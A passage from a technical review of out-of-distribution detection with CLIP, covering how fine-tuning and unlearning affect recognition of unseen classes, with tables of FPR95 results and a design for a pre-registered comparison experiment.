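The objection to categories also doesn't apply to a classifier with a fixed label list. Under Ming and Li's task-based definition, anyone can check whether a class is unseen by reading the list. The detector only has to identify what belongs on the list, and the pre-training data doesn't affect which answer is correct. Lin and colleagues' argument is stronger for a general chatbot, which has no such list.

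It also applies to some extent to near classes. A list shows which names are on it, but not always what each name covers, as with "polka-dotted" and "dotted". A team that sorts textures would have to decide where one ends and the other begins before it could tell whether its detector had made a mistake.

The task-based definition determines which images a detector should flag, but not whether flagging is harder when the model has never seen the class, even in pretraining. A product launched after CLIP's training is new to both the task and CLIP, so results on foxes may not apply to it.

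### Removing classes from CLIP

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain CLIP without certain classes, because the company has not released the training data. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to get the same effect by making CLIP forget them. They adapted a technique called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which works as follows:

1. Measure how important each of the model's parameters is for classifying the images to forget ($F_f$) and a set of images to retain ($F_r$). The measure is Fisher information, which is high if small changes to the parameter would strongly affect the loss.
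2. Select the parameters for which $F_f > \alpha F_r$, where $\alpha$ sets how selective the method is.
3. Multiply each selected parameter by

$$\beta = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_r}{F_f},\, 1\right)$$

With $\lambda$ = 1, a parameter ten times as important for the images to forget as for the other images shrinks to a tenth of its value. Parameters that matter for both sets change little or not at all.

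Kravets and colleagues did this separately for seven datasets, including dog breeds, birds and car models. Zero-shot accuracy on the forgotten dataset fell almost to zero, while accuracy on five other datasets fell by about 3 points or less on average. They then tuned the damaged model on a few labelled images of the forgotten classes. CoOp's accuracy averaged 15.3% across the seven datasets and training sets of 1 to 16 images per class, compared with 71.4% for the original CLIP. With 16 images per class, it reached only 22.0%. Much of CoOp's usual success therefore seems to come from knowledge that CLIP already had. CoOp's prompt is also too small to hold much information about a hundred new classes.

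SEPRES, the paper's own method, also adds trainable numbers to the class vectors, and its average fell only from 75.4% to about 56%. Either SEPRES learned the classes again from a few images, or the unlearning was incomplete and SEPRES recovered some of what remained.

To check the unlearning, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out dogs, birds or vehicles, and compared them with models trained on these classes and then made to unlearn them. They conclude that the two kinds of model behave similarly, and for most methods accuracy is low with both. But SEPRES reached 34.7% on birds after unlearning and 17.5% with the model trained without birds. On dogs, it reached 17.0% and 9.7%. This suggests that unlearning hides some knowledge without removing it, in which case the main benchmark understates how hard truly new classes would be.

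All these figures measure how accurately a model names classes after tuning on them. Testing whether a model can flag unseen classes would instead require making CLIP forget foxes but not dog breeds, tuning it on the breeds, and checking whether it rejects foxes. Kravets and colleagues did not test this, but their plots of the image vectors hint at what might happen. In the model trained on everything, images of each bird species formed a compact group apart from the other classes. In the model trained without birds, and in the one that had forgotten them, the groups were more spread out and overlapped much more with other classes.

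A detector would have more trouble flagging birds in those two models, because more of the birds overlap with known classes. This evidence is only visual and comes from two-dimensional projections of a small model's vectors. But if full-size CLIP behaves the same way, error rates measured on familiar animals and plants understate the errors to expect in the uses Kravets and colleagues have in mind, such as recognising emerging diseases or new kinds of harmful AI-generated images.

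## What fine-tuning makes the model forget

Kravets and colleagues deliberately made CLIP forget classes. Fine-tuning can cause similar forgetting unintentionally, because its loss depends only on how well the model separates the known classes from one another.

Suppose an encoder describes each image with two numbers. The first separates beagles from pugs, and the second separates dogs from foxes. Beagles lie at (1, 0), pugs at (−1, 0) and foxes at (1, 1), so a fox is half as far from a beagle as a pug is. Fine-tuning on dog photographs lowers the loss by moving the breeds further apart in the first number. The second number is zero for every training image, so shrinking its scale doesn't affect the loss. But both numbers come from the same weights, and a weight change that separates the breeds can also shrink the second number. Beagles might end up at (2, 0), pugs at (−2, 0) and foxes at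 (2, 0.1). The breed classifier would then have improved, but a fox would be only a fortieth as far from a beagle as a pug is.

CoOp can't remove the distinction from the image vectors, because it moves only the class vectors. Researchers count both kinds of change as forgetting.

Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet changes its encoder. Zero-shot CLIP relies more on an object's shape, as opposed to its texture, than other ImageNet models do, and fine-tuning weakens this preference.

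### How much of the model each method changes

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lies between light and full fine-tuning. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

In the image encoder of CLIP-B, a typical $W$ has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. $B$ and $A$ together have 12,288 entries when the rank $r$ is 8. LoRA therefore trains few numbers, but it changes what the encoder computes for every image, including images of foxes.

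| Method | Numbers trained (approximate) | Can image vectors change? |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 4 context vectors | 2,000 | No |
| Tip-Adapter-F, 100 classes | 820,000 | No |
| LoRA, rank 8, two matrices per layer | 295,000 | Yes |
| Last two layers of the image encoder | 14 million | Yes |
| Whole image encoder | 86 million | Yes |

The number of trained parameters poorly predicts the risk of forgetting. Tip-Adapter-F trains almost three times as many parameters as LoRA but leaves every image vector unchanged.

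Losing information isn't always harmful. In *SeTAR*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) split one weight matrix in each layer of CLIP into components and deleted up to 40% of them, starting with the smallest. They chose how many to delete using LoCoOp's loss, which needs only known-class images. Without any training, this lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 43.09% to 40.24% on ImageNet-1k, and from 37.24% to 32.46% with the object classes of Pascal-VOC as known. A second version, which trains only the small components, did better than both ordinary LoRA and LoCoOp. This suggests that it matters which parts of the weights a method changes, as well as how many.

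### Tuned encoders on ImageNet-1k

In *LoCoOp*, Miyai and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a full training set may destroy CLIP's rich representations. Their ImageNet-1k comparison includes fine-tuned models with an average FPR95 of 47.75% with ODIN, 50.20% with ViM and 42.19% with KNN, compared with 42.82% for zero-shot CLIP with MCM. At first sight, the extra training either made almost no difference or made detection worse.

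These figures come from *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023). Tao and colleagues tuned only the last two of the image encoder's twelve layers and added a new classifier, so these are not results for full fine-tuning. Miyai and colleagues call the methods "fully supervised", but that term refers to the amount of training data.

The three rows also evaluate the same tuned model with three different scores, and the zero-shot row uses a fourth score. Tao and colleagues tested six scores on this model and on another model tuned on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent.

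| Model and score | 100 known classes | 1,000 known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, MCM | 24.72 | 43.55 |
| Tuned, KNN | 17.91 | 42.19 |
| Tuned, Energy | 19.27 | 47.67 |
| Tuned, ODIN | 21.11 | 47.75 |
| Tuned, ViM | 28.00 | 50.20 |
| Tuned, GradNorm | 38.61 | 80.82 |
| Tuned, MSP | 41.87 | 67.31 |

With 1,000 known classes, the same tuned model accepts between 42% and 81% of the unseen images, depending on the score. This range is far larger than the gap between the tuned model and zero-shot CLIP. To isolate the effect of tuning, one would also have to apply KNN, which measures the distance to stored training images, to the untuned image vectors, and the table doesn't include that result. The table is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. With 100 known classes, the tuned model does better on three of the six scores.

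The training loss matters too. Tao and colleagues' own method tunes the same two layers but keeps the class-name vectors as the classifier. It also creates stand-in outliers by adding noise to the image vectors of the most isolated training images. With 100 known classes, its FPR95 rose from 5.76% to 17.94% when they replaced the classification loss with ordinary cross-entropy. Keeping the link to the class names may therefore prevent much of the damage. On ImageNet-1k, the method's FPR95 was 37.93%, but Miyai and colleagues got 42.20% when they reran it, about the same as zero-shot CLIP.

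Tu and colleagues' 32 tuned models all use MSP, which allows a fairer comparison of two ways of tuning. Some were tuned on ImageNet-12K, which has more images and classes, and then on ImageNet-1k. They detected images from unseen classes better on all five test collections than models tuned on ImageNet-1k alone, although they were no more accurate. This fits the forgetting explanation, because a model that has to separate more classes has to preserve more distinctions. Another possible explanation is that the additional classes include some of the "unseen" ones.

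Detection can also get worse with more training data even when the encoder has forgotten nothing. In *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), a linear probe, which leaves the encoder fixed, generally had a lower FPR95 when trained on more images. But with one of the six detection methods, FPR95 rose from 55.58% with two images per class to 62.58% with the full training set.

### KR-NFT and the switch to a new label list

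*Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning* tests forgetting with detection itself as the outcome. Its method, KR-NFT, builds on NegLabel, which makes 10,000 dictionary words compete with the known names. Both encoders stay fixed, and training adjusts only the text vectors:

1. **Crop the training images.** Like Local-Prompt, KR-NFT uses the best-matching crops as class examples and the worst-matching ones as stand-in outliers. It takes 256 crops from each of four images per class and keeps 32 of each kind.
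2. **Rescale and shift the text vectors.** Each text vector $c$ becomes

$$c' = \text{normalise}\left(\alpha(v)\,c + \beta(v)\right)$$

where the multiplication is entry by entry. A small network adapts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the image vector $v$. Known names and negative labels have separate versions of both.

3. **Train with three losses.** One rewards the correct name for the class examples. The second penalises outlier crops that match known names. The third is the average of $1 - \cos(c, c')$ over all the words, which keeps the new text vectors close to the original ones.

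The method has about 6,000 trainable parameters. The paper then tests the tuned model with a different label list. For example, after training on ImageNet-1k, the model is given the ten class names of CIFAR-10 and has to accept images of those classes and flag images of digits, house numbers, scenes and textures. The table shows how FPR95 (in percent) changes as the method's parts are added one by one.

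| What training changes | ImageNet-1k list | CIFAR-10 list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (NegLabel) | 25.40 | 12.15 |
| Rescaling and shifting, same for all images | 25.02 | 26.08 |
| The same, adapted to each image | 25.21 | 20.43 |
| With the loss that keeps vectors close | 25.09 | 11.86 |
| With separate versions for negative labels | 22.79 | 11.41 |

These results are good evidence that even very light tuning can cause forgetting. The image encoder and the form of the score are the same in every row, yet the simplest version more than doubles the error on the new list while barely improving detection on the old one. Keeping the text vectors close to their original positions removes this increase in error.

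The main comparison covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four datasets whose closely related classes are split evenly between known and unseen. A second test keeps the ImageNet class names but takes the known-class images from four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renderings. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. LAPT is another prompt-tuning method.

| Method | New label lists | New image styles |
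|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, MCM | 45.84 | 70.84 |
| LoCoOp | 52.21 | 76.65 |
| ID-like | 63.09 | 63.46 |
| LAPT | 40.43 | 44.90 |
| Zero-shot, NegLabel | 35.82 | 30.26 |
| KR-NFT | 34.99 | 28.13 |

(Both LoCoOp averages appear to be misprints. The individual results average 51.21% and 75.65%.)

LoCoOp and ID-like, both designed to protect against unseen classes, do worse than zero-shot MCM on new label lists. On new styles, LoCoOp is still worse than MCM but ID-like is better, so a model can show one kind of forgetting without the other. The paper's heat maps suggest a reason for LoCoOp's results. Its training makes class names respond less to backgrounds, but on new classes and styles they also respond less to the object.

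The KR-NFT paper highlights improvements over LAPT of 5.44 points on new label lists and 16.77 points on new styles. Compared with NegLabel, which involves no training, KR-NFT gains 0.8 and 2.1 points. Its main achievement is to tune the model without making it worse elsewhere.

Changing the label list after tuning is also a different test from keeping the list and showing the model unseen classes. The pet classifier's team keeps its list of breeds and wants to know how the model handles foxes. In the CIFAR-10 test, the tuned model gets a list it never trained on and must accept frogs and aeroplanes as known classes. Its errors may come from scoring those classes too low.

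For the original class list, forgetting may even be harmless. KR-NFT uses a loss that keeps text vectors close to limit forgetting, but it detected better without that loss on ImageNet-1k, the classes it was tuned on. Its average FPR95 was 19.08% without the loss and 22.79% with it. Those averages come from the usual far collections. On near classes, KR-NFT had an FPR95 of 67.24%, hardly better than NegLabel's 68.18%.

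The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For the CIFAR-10 list, LoCoOp's FPR95 is 26.36% in the main comparison but 17.35% in a later table on computing requirements. ID-like's is 39.98% in one and 54.99% in the other. With the lower figure, LoCoOp's average on new label lists would be about 48.2%, still worse than zero-shot MCM but by 2.4 points instead of more than 5, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

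### Watching for forgetting during training

A team can't measure forgetting on classes it has no images of. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) looked for warning signs of forgetting in unlabelled images from the fine-tuning task.

Xia tuned CLIP-B/32 on satellite images and pet breeds, using LoRA and full fine-tuning of the image encoder, and later checked the findings on textures and traffic signs. Both methods also trained a new classifier and left the text encoder fixed. To measure forgetting, Xia put the original class-name vectors back and tested the tuned encoder on CIFAR-100. Retention is the tuned encoder's accuracy as a share of the original 61.33%. The table shows results, in percent, for the settings with the best validation accuracy.

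| Task | Full: task accuracy | Full: retention | LoRA: task accuracy | LoRA: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 97.2 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| Pet breeds | 88.3 | 21.8 | 89.9 | 97.7 |
| Textures | 71.8 | 21.4 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 94.6 | 7.0 | 80.8 | 67.2 |

LoRA forgot far less on every task. This came with a large loss of accuracy only on traffic signs, and on pets LoRA was also more accurate.

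How far the weights move doesn't fully explain how much the model forgets. Tuning only the last layer at a high learning rate changed the encoder's weights more than one full fine-tuning run did, yet it preserved 83.8% of the original accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the full run. The forgetting from full fine-tuning is partly reversible. Averaging the weights of the tuned and original encoders raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8% on the satellite task, and task accuracy was still 94.5%.

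The most useful warning sign was centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two tables of similarities between the same few hundred images, one computed from the original encoder's features ($K$) and one from the tuned encoder's ($L$):

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between two tables of how images relate to one another, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. A value of 1 means that these relationships have not changed. Across 48 runs, the rank correlation between CKA and retention was 0.960, and it was already 0.959 after the first of six passes through the data. On textures and traffic signs, the correlation was 0.952. Part of this reflects obvious differences between runs, such as a higher learning rate. Within a single task and method, the average correlation was 0.787. Xia had expected changes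 in the encoder's attention to reveal forgetting, but their direction varied from task to task.

Xia did not test CKA on detecting unseen classes. Retention has the same limitation as base-to-new accuracy, because the experimenter supplies the class names. There are also reasons to doubt that CKA would work equally well for detection. In the example with two numbers, the distances between beagles and pugs all double, which leaves CKA at exactly 1, and the dog photographs do not show that the foxes have moved almost on top of the beagles. For CoOp and KR-NFT, CKA is always 1 because the image vectors never change, although KR-NFT's own experiments show that this kind of tuning can cause forgetting.

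The encoder may also have lost less than low retention suggests. Training with a new classifier does nothing to keep the image vectors aligned with the original class names. If the vectors all rotated together, accuracy with those names could collapse even though the vectors for foxes stayed as far from those for beagles as before. A detector that compares images with stored images would still work in that case.

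Other studies show that tuning more of the model can lower or raise accuracy on new classes. In *CLIP-FMoE*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger CLIP model on general images with detailed captions, and its average zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets fell from 69.62% to 66.08%. Accuracy fell by almost 9 points on car models but rose by nearly 4 on scenes. In *TACO*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that tuning on videos raised the harmonic mean of accuracy on other video datasets from 60.9% to 66.3%. They found that a moderate change in how the model matches images with names helps it adapt from photographs to video, while a large change is associated with worse results.

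### Encoders newer than CLIP

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from CLIP models released in 2021. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compares CLIP-B/16 with two models from 2025, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, keeping the weights of all three fixed. The table shows the lowest FPR95, in percent, that any score reached without a dictionary of negative labels.

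| Known classes | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 53.1 (GL-MCM) | 48.4 (GL-MCM) | 52.1 (MCM) |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5 (MS) | 8.0 (MS) | 8.8 (MCM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 (MS) | 32.6 (MS) | 39.7 (MS) |
| DomainNet (several image styles) | 84.6 (Energy) | 83.5 (MSP) | 81.6 (Energy) |

The newer models are much better on CIFAR-100 and only slightly better on ImageNet-1k. SigLIP 2 also had the advantage of larger input images. None of the three comes close to working on DomainNet. The best score changed with the model for 7 of the 13 sets of known classes, so a team that replaces CLIP can't assume its old score is still the best.

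De la Jara and colleagues propose a way to depend less on that choice. For each image, they take the original score, the strength of its best match, and how far that match exceeds the average. They convert each of these to a percentile among known images and use the lowest. On five sets of known classes, this cut the average FPR95 of CLIP with MCM from 42.6% to 30.5%, using only unlabelled known images. A milder version improved detection of far classes for all 15 combinations of five scores and three models, and of near classes for 14. They designed the milder version after seeing the first one fail in some cases, so its results are less independent than they look. They did not try either version on a tuned model.

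The closest evidence on the effect of tuning newer encoders comes from a different task, telling real photographs from AI-generated images. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) trained models on this task and tested them on images from other sources. It compared LoRA with a linear probe on MetaCLIP 2, the Perception Encoder and DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. LoRA was less accurate in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, the Perception Encoder's accuracy was 95.9% with the probe and 63.5% with LoRA. A larger update did not always do more harm, since LoRA on MetaCLIP 2 was more accurate at rank 8 than at rank 4 on all three test sets.

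These models were trained on both real and generated images, so the test images came from unfamiliar sources but belonged to familiar classes. Tests of this kind of shift can also give the opposite result. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven tuning methods on familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. Full fine-tuning was the most accurate, at 73%, and the linear probe was the least accurate, at 61%.

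## An experiment that would settle the question

Comparisons of tuning methods often disagree because they differ in several respects at once, such as the model, the number of training images and the score. A decisive experiment would test every combination on the same images. *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports part of such an experiment, for an image encoder without a text encoder. It compares four ways of tuning on ImageNet-1k, with 2 to 16 images per class and with the full training set, and applies six scores to each tuned model. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, for two of the scores. The adapter adds small modules inside each layer, and the prompt adds ten trainable vectors in front of each layer.

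| Images per class, score | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Adapter | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, energy | 88.97 | 50.09 | 61.94 | 46.92 |
| 16, energy | 48.00 | 34.62 | 34.85 | 40.90 |
| All, energy | 39.09 | 34.38 | 41.01 | 39.86 |
| 2, KNN | 75.84 | 55.58 | 53.02 | 54.25 |
| 16, KNN | 49.81 | 57.67 | 47.30 | 51.32 |
| All, KNN | 43.28 | 62.58 | 59.58 | 64.52 |

KNN ignores the classifier, so the linear probe's KNN results are those of the untuned encoder. Compared with that baseline, full fine-tuning on two images per class raised the error by 20 points, and full fine-tuning on all the data lowered it by 19. Either condition alone would have led to the opposite conclusion about full fine-tuning from the other.

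### The models to compare

For CLIP, the experiment needs the zero-shot model and at least five tuned versions: CoOp, LoCoOp, an adapter, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Comparing LoCoOp with CoOp shows the effect of adding protection to ordinary prompt tuning. LoRA and full fine-tuning should keep the class-name vectors as the classifier, as CLIPood does, so that MS and MCM are defined the same way for every model.

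The experiment should train each method separately on 1 image per class, 16 images per class and the full training set. The full training set needs a fixed-size adapter instead of Tip-Adapter-F, which stores every training image and would have over 650 million trainable parameters on ImageNet-1k. With five runs per method and training size, the design requires 75 tuned models for each list of known classes.

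Extra scores take little compute, so the experiment should compute MS, MSP and MCM for every model. KNN on the image vectors is worth adding because it shows whether a change comes from the encoder or from the class vectors. It also checks the code, since CoOp's KNN results should exactly match zero-shot CLIP's.

Learning rates need particular care. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained 80 models with LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same four learning rates. After training on pet breeds, the LoRA models averaged 58.01% accuracy on CIFAR-100, close to the original model's 60.22%, while the fully fine-tuned models averaged 8.54%. But LoRA's average includes models trained at the lowest rate, which had hardly learned the task and reached only 19.13% accuracy on the breeds. At the rate that was best for each method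 on the breeds, both reached about 91% to 92% there, and LoRA still kept far more accuracy on CIFAR-100 (51.91% against 5.01%).

These figures concern naming rather than detection, but they show that a tuned model can look safe because it has barely changed. The experiment should therefore try the same range of learning rates for each method, select one by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, and report the results for all of them.

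### What to fix before testing

The order of the steps matters as much as their content:

1. Choose the CLIP version, the lists of known classes, the tuning methods and the scores, with MCM's temperature fixed at 1.
2. Train the models, and choose learning rates and stopping points by accuracy on held-out known images.
3. Set a threshold for each model and score that accepts 95% of a separate set of known images.
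4. Publish the models, the thresholds, the main comparison and the rules for interpreting it.
5. Open the unseen sets and score them once.

The standard protocol for comparing detectors differs from this in step 2. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use outlier images to choose each detector's settings and the best saved version of a model. They keep the classes of these images separate from the test classes, which improves on earlier work that tuned on the test images themselves. But the outliers are still OOD labels, and Mondal and colleagues found that choosing the settings with a different outlier set can change how the detectors rank.

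The published plan should also define FPR95. Zhang and colleagues and *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) both count unseen images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of known images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unseen ones. Setting that threshold requires unseen images, so the experiment needs the other version, as in step 3.

AUROC is the same under both definitions, but it is unsuitable as the main outcome. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that one detector can have a higher AUROC than another and still catch fewer unseen images at every false-alarm rate below some limit. A team that can tolerate at most 5% false alarms cares only about the part of the ROC curve at or below that rate.

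### Which images to test on

Unseen classes should lie at several distances from the known ones, and the experimenters should define those distances before they see any scores. For ImageNet-1k, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unseen collections into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors. This is reasonable for describing a benchmark, but the "near" label would no longer be accurate if a new tuning method made those collections easy.

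A class hierarchy gives a definition that doesn't depend on the detectors. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) hold out some classes from every broader group. They also rotate the unseen classes through several test sets, keeping all images of a class together. They divide the known images so that every known class appears in each part.

To check the method, they first ran a larger set of experiments and recorded which detectors differed significantly. In the best case, the rotated tests reproduced these differences with an agreement score of 9.86 out of 10. The experiments used small images, letters, digits and textures, so the agreement may not carry over to CLIP.

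The split between known and unseen classes should also change between runs, because a single random split may happen to be easy. If each of the five runs uses its own split, shared by all the tuning methods, the results reflect variation in both the split and the training without adding runs. But it is then impossible to tell which of the two contributed more.

Four kinds of unseen class would cover the disputed ground:

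- held-out classes from the same broader group as a known class, such as another dog breed
- held-out classes from other groups in the same dataset
- the usual far collections, for comparison with earlier results
- things that did not exist when CLIP's training data was collected

The last kind needs new photographs. OpenAI published CLIP in early 2021, so a car model first shown in 2022 cannot be in its training data. The experimenters should photograph the listed older cars at the same time and in the same places, or a detector might react to the setting instead of the car. Removing classes by unlearning, as Kravets and colleagues did, would be a useful second test, but the model may retain some knowledge of those classes.

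The known classes should include domains where CLIP performs poorly. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that zero-shot accuracy collapses on fungi and plant diseases, and that full fine-tuning is then indispensable. Ordinary captions rarely contain names like "cedar apple rust leaf", even though "apple" and "leaf" are common words. If the text encoder represents such names poorly, methods that leave the image encoder fixed may have little useful information to draw on.

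Finally, the test needs sketches, blurred pictures and other new styles of the known classes. The simplest measure is the share of these images that each detector flags as unseen at its fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues add such images to the known classes in their test, which lowers most detectors' AUROC on near classes by more than 10 points. The experiment should follow Noda and colleagues, who add the same styles to the unseen classes as well, so that a detector gains nothing by treating every sketch as unseen.

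They also report that new styles hurt few-shot methods more than zero-shot ones. In their table, AUROC falls by an average of 5.9 points for the four few-shot methods and 5.3 for the five zero-shot ones. With three training runs, a difference that small could be due to chance.

### How many images

Suppose zero-shot CLIP has an FPR95 of 40% and a tuned model has 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, with separate samples for the two models, the experiment needs

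$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.37 \times 0.63\,\right]}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}100$$

unseen images per model. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of the difference is in the denominator, so detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many images.

Testing both models on the same images reduces the number of images needed. Only images that one model accepts and the other flags help show which model is better. If $d$ is the share of such images, the test needs roughly $7.85\,d/0.03^2$ images in total.

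| Share of images on which the models disagree | Unseen images needed |
|---|---|
| 47% (what unrelated decisions would give) | 4,100 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 870 |

A CoOp model starts from an ordinary prompt, so it may well disagree with zero-shot CLIP on only a small share of images.

The calculation treats the thresholds as exact, although they come from a limited number of known images. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain how much this matters. With $n$ known images, the share of new known images that a detector really flags follows a Beta distribution:

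$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor 0.05\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

With 1,000 known images, the share of known images accepted has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the scores of known and unseen images follow bell curves of equal width and FPR95 is 40%, an error of that size shifts the share of unseen images accepted by about 2.6 points, nearly the whole difference that the experiment is meant to detect. With 10,000 known images, the shift is about 0.8 points, but the power would still fall from 80% to about 50% if the two models used separate sets of that size. Using the same known images for both models also helps here, and 50,000 images would be safer.

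Novello and colleagues propose corrected versions of FPR95 and AUROC that are unlikely to overstate a detector's performance. These suit a safety certificate, but an interval around the difference between two models' scores is more informative for comparing them.

### Why classes and training runs count

A detector that accepts one photograph of a fox will probably accept many others, so 100 photographs of foxes tell us less than single photographs of 100 species. If each class has $m$ images and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a class, $n$ images are worth only

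$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table assumes an invented value of $\rho$ = 0.1 and classes of equal size. The rows for iWildCam and FMoW combine the images from familiar and new places or years.

| Unseen set | Classes | Images | Worth in independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 980 | 49,000 | 8,300 |
| ImageNet-X | 500 | 25,000 | 4,200 |
| iWildCam | 91 | 32,618 | 890 |
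| Textures | 47 | 5,640 | 440 |
| FMoW | 31 | 18,725 | 310 |

On this assumption, ImageNet-X is just large enough for a comparison between separate samples. The two specialised sets, where evidence is scarcest, are much too small despite their many images. More photographs of the same 31 types of building would hardly help. The true correlation is unknown, and it may be lower for the difference between two models than for either model alone.

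The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data and recalculates the result, can give an interval that allows for this. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* uses 1,000 such samples for its intervals and significance tests. In this experiment, each sample should draw whole classes and whole training runs instead of single images.

The number of training runs matters most when images are scarce. Lu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9.39 points for one-image CoOp on iNaturalist. With that much variation, distinguishing a 3-point change from zero would take about 77 runs. With 16 images per class, the average over the far collections varied much less, so five runs are probably enough. For the one-image condition, the experimenters should either do many more runs or accept that they can detect only large effects.

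Out of 60 tests at the 5% level, about three would come out significant by chance even if tuning had no effect. It is therefore better to name one main comparison in advance: CoOp with 16 images per class against zero-shot CLIP, both scored with MCM. With ten equally important comparisons, a simple correction would raise the number of images required from 4,100 to about 7,000. The experimenters should also keep to the chosen significance level. Xia, for example, lists a difference with a p-value of 0.0699 as significant.

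### Which parts exist already

Several groups have carried out large parts of this design.

| Study | Models compared | Same scores for all | Images per class | Near classes | New styles | Unfamiliar domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and Li | Zero-shot, prompts, adapters | Yes | Mostly 16 | No | No | No |
| Noda and colleagues | Zero-shot, prompts | No | Mostly 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
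| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | Zero-shot, linear probe, separate classifier | Yes | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Full, probe, adapter, prompt (no text encoder) | Yes | 2 to all | One test | No | No |

OpenOOD v1.5 provides test sets, code and results for about 40 methods, but Zhang and colleagues left out fine-tuned CLIP because Ming and Li had already studied it. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) has the widest comparison of tuning methods on CLIP itself, covering seven alternatives to standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, including CoOp and Tip-Adapter.

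Four of the seven fine-tuning methods mostly improved both accuracy and detection. Three of them can change the encoder's weights. FLYP continues training with CLIP's image-text loss, LP-FT trains a linear probe before tuning everything, and WiSE-FT averages the tuned and original weights. The fourth, PromptSRC, learns prompts. LP-FT models also detected unseen images better than expected from their accuracy, based on the trend among zero-shot models. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to harm detection, and the experiment should vary the fine-tuning method.

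The four studies in the table share three main gaps. None includes LoRA, uses classes that first appeared after CLIP's training, or follows a published plan that fixes every choice before the test.

### What each result would mean

The rules below compare each tuned model with zero-shot CLIP using the same score and ignore FPR95 differences smaller than 3 points.

**Light fine-tuning helps.** The results would support this view if CoOp and the adapter, trained on 16 images per class and scored with MCM, lowered the error by at least 3 points on near and far classes, in familiar and unfamiliar domains, with every interval excluding zero. They would also have to avoid flagging noticeably more known images in new styles. Finally, they would have to beat zero-shot CLIP with MS, because otherwise a team could get the same benefit by changing the score.

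The experiment would show that ordinary fine-tuning needs protection only if CoOp did worse than zero-shot CLIP and LoCoOp did not. If both did better than CLIP and LoCoOp did best, protection would be useful but unnecessary. If both did worse, this kind of protection would have failed.

The claim that data from known classes cannot show a detector how to recognise unseen ones is partly mathematical. An experiment cannot overturn the mathematics, but it can show how much the claim matters in practice. After publishing the main results, the experimenters would train an oracle like Li and colleagues', using labelled images of the unseen classes, and test it on other images of those classes. The claim would gain strong support if the oracle separated many unseen classes almost perfectly from the known ones while every fixed detector accepted most images of those classes as known. If the fixed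 detectors came close to the oracle on every unseen class, the theoretical limits would matter little for classes like those tested.

Existing results suggest that the answer will differ by setting, since CoOp improved detection on ImageNet and worsened it on camera-trap photographs. To show such a split, the experimenters have to test the difference between the two effects. A significant gain in one setting and none in the other is not enough, because the second test may have been too small to detect a gain. Detecting a 3-point gap between the effects takes twice as many images in each setting, or about 8,200 per model with separate samples.

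Even if a detector failed badly on none of 500 randomly chosen unseen classes, we could be only 95% confident that it fails badly on fewer than 0.6% of the classes in the pool they came from. With 20 newly launched car models, that figure rises to 14%. Neither figure applies to classes outside the pool, such as a manufacturing defect that nobody has photographed yet.
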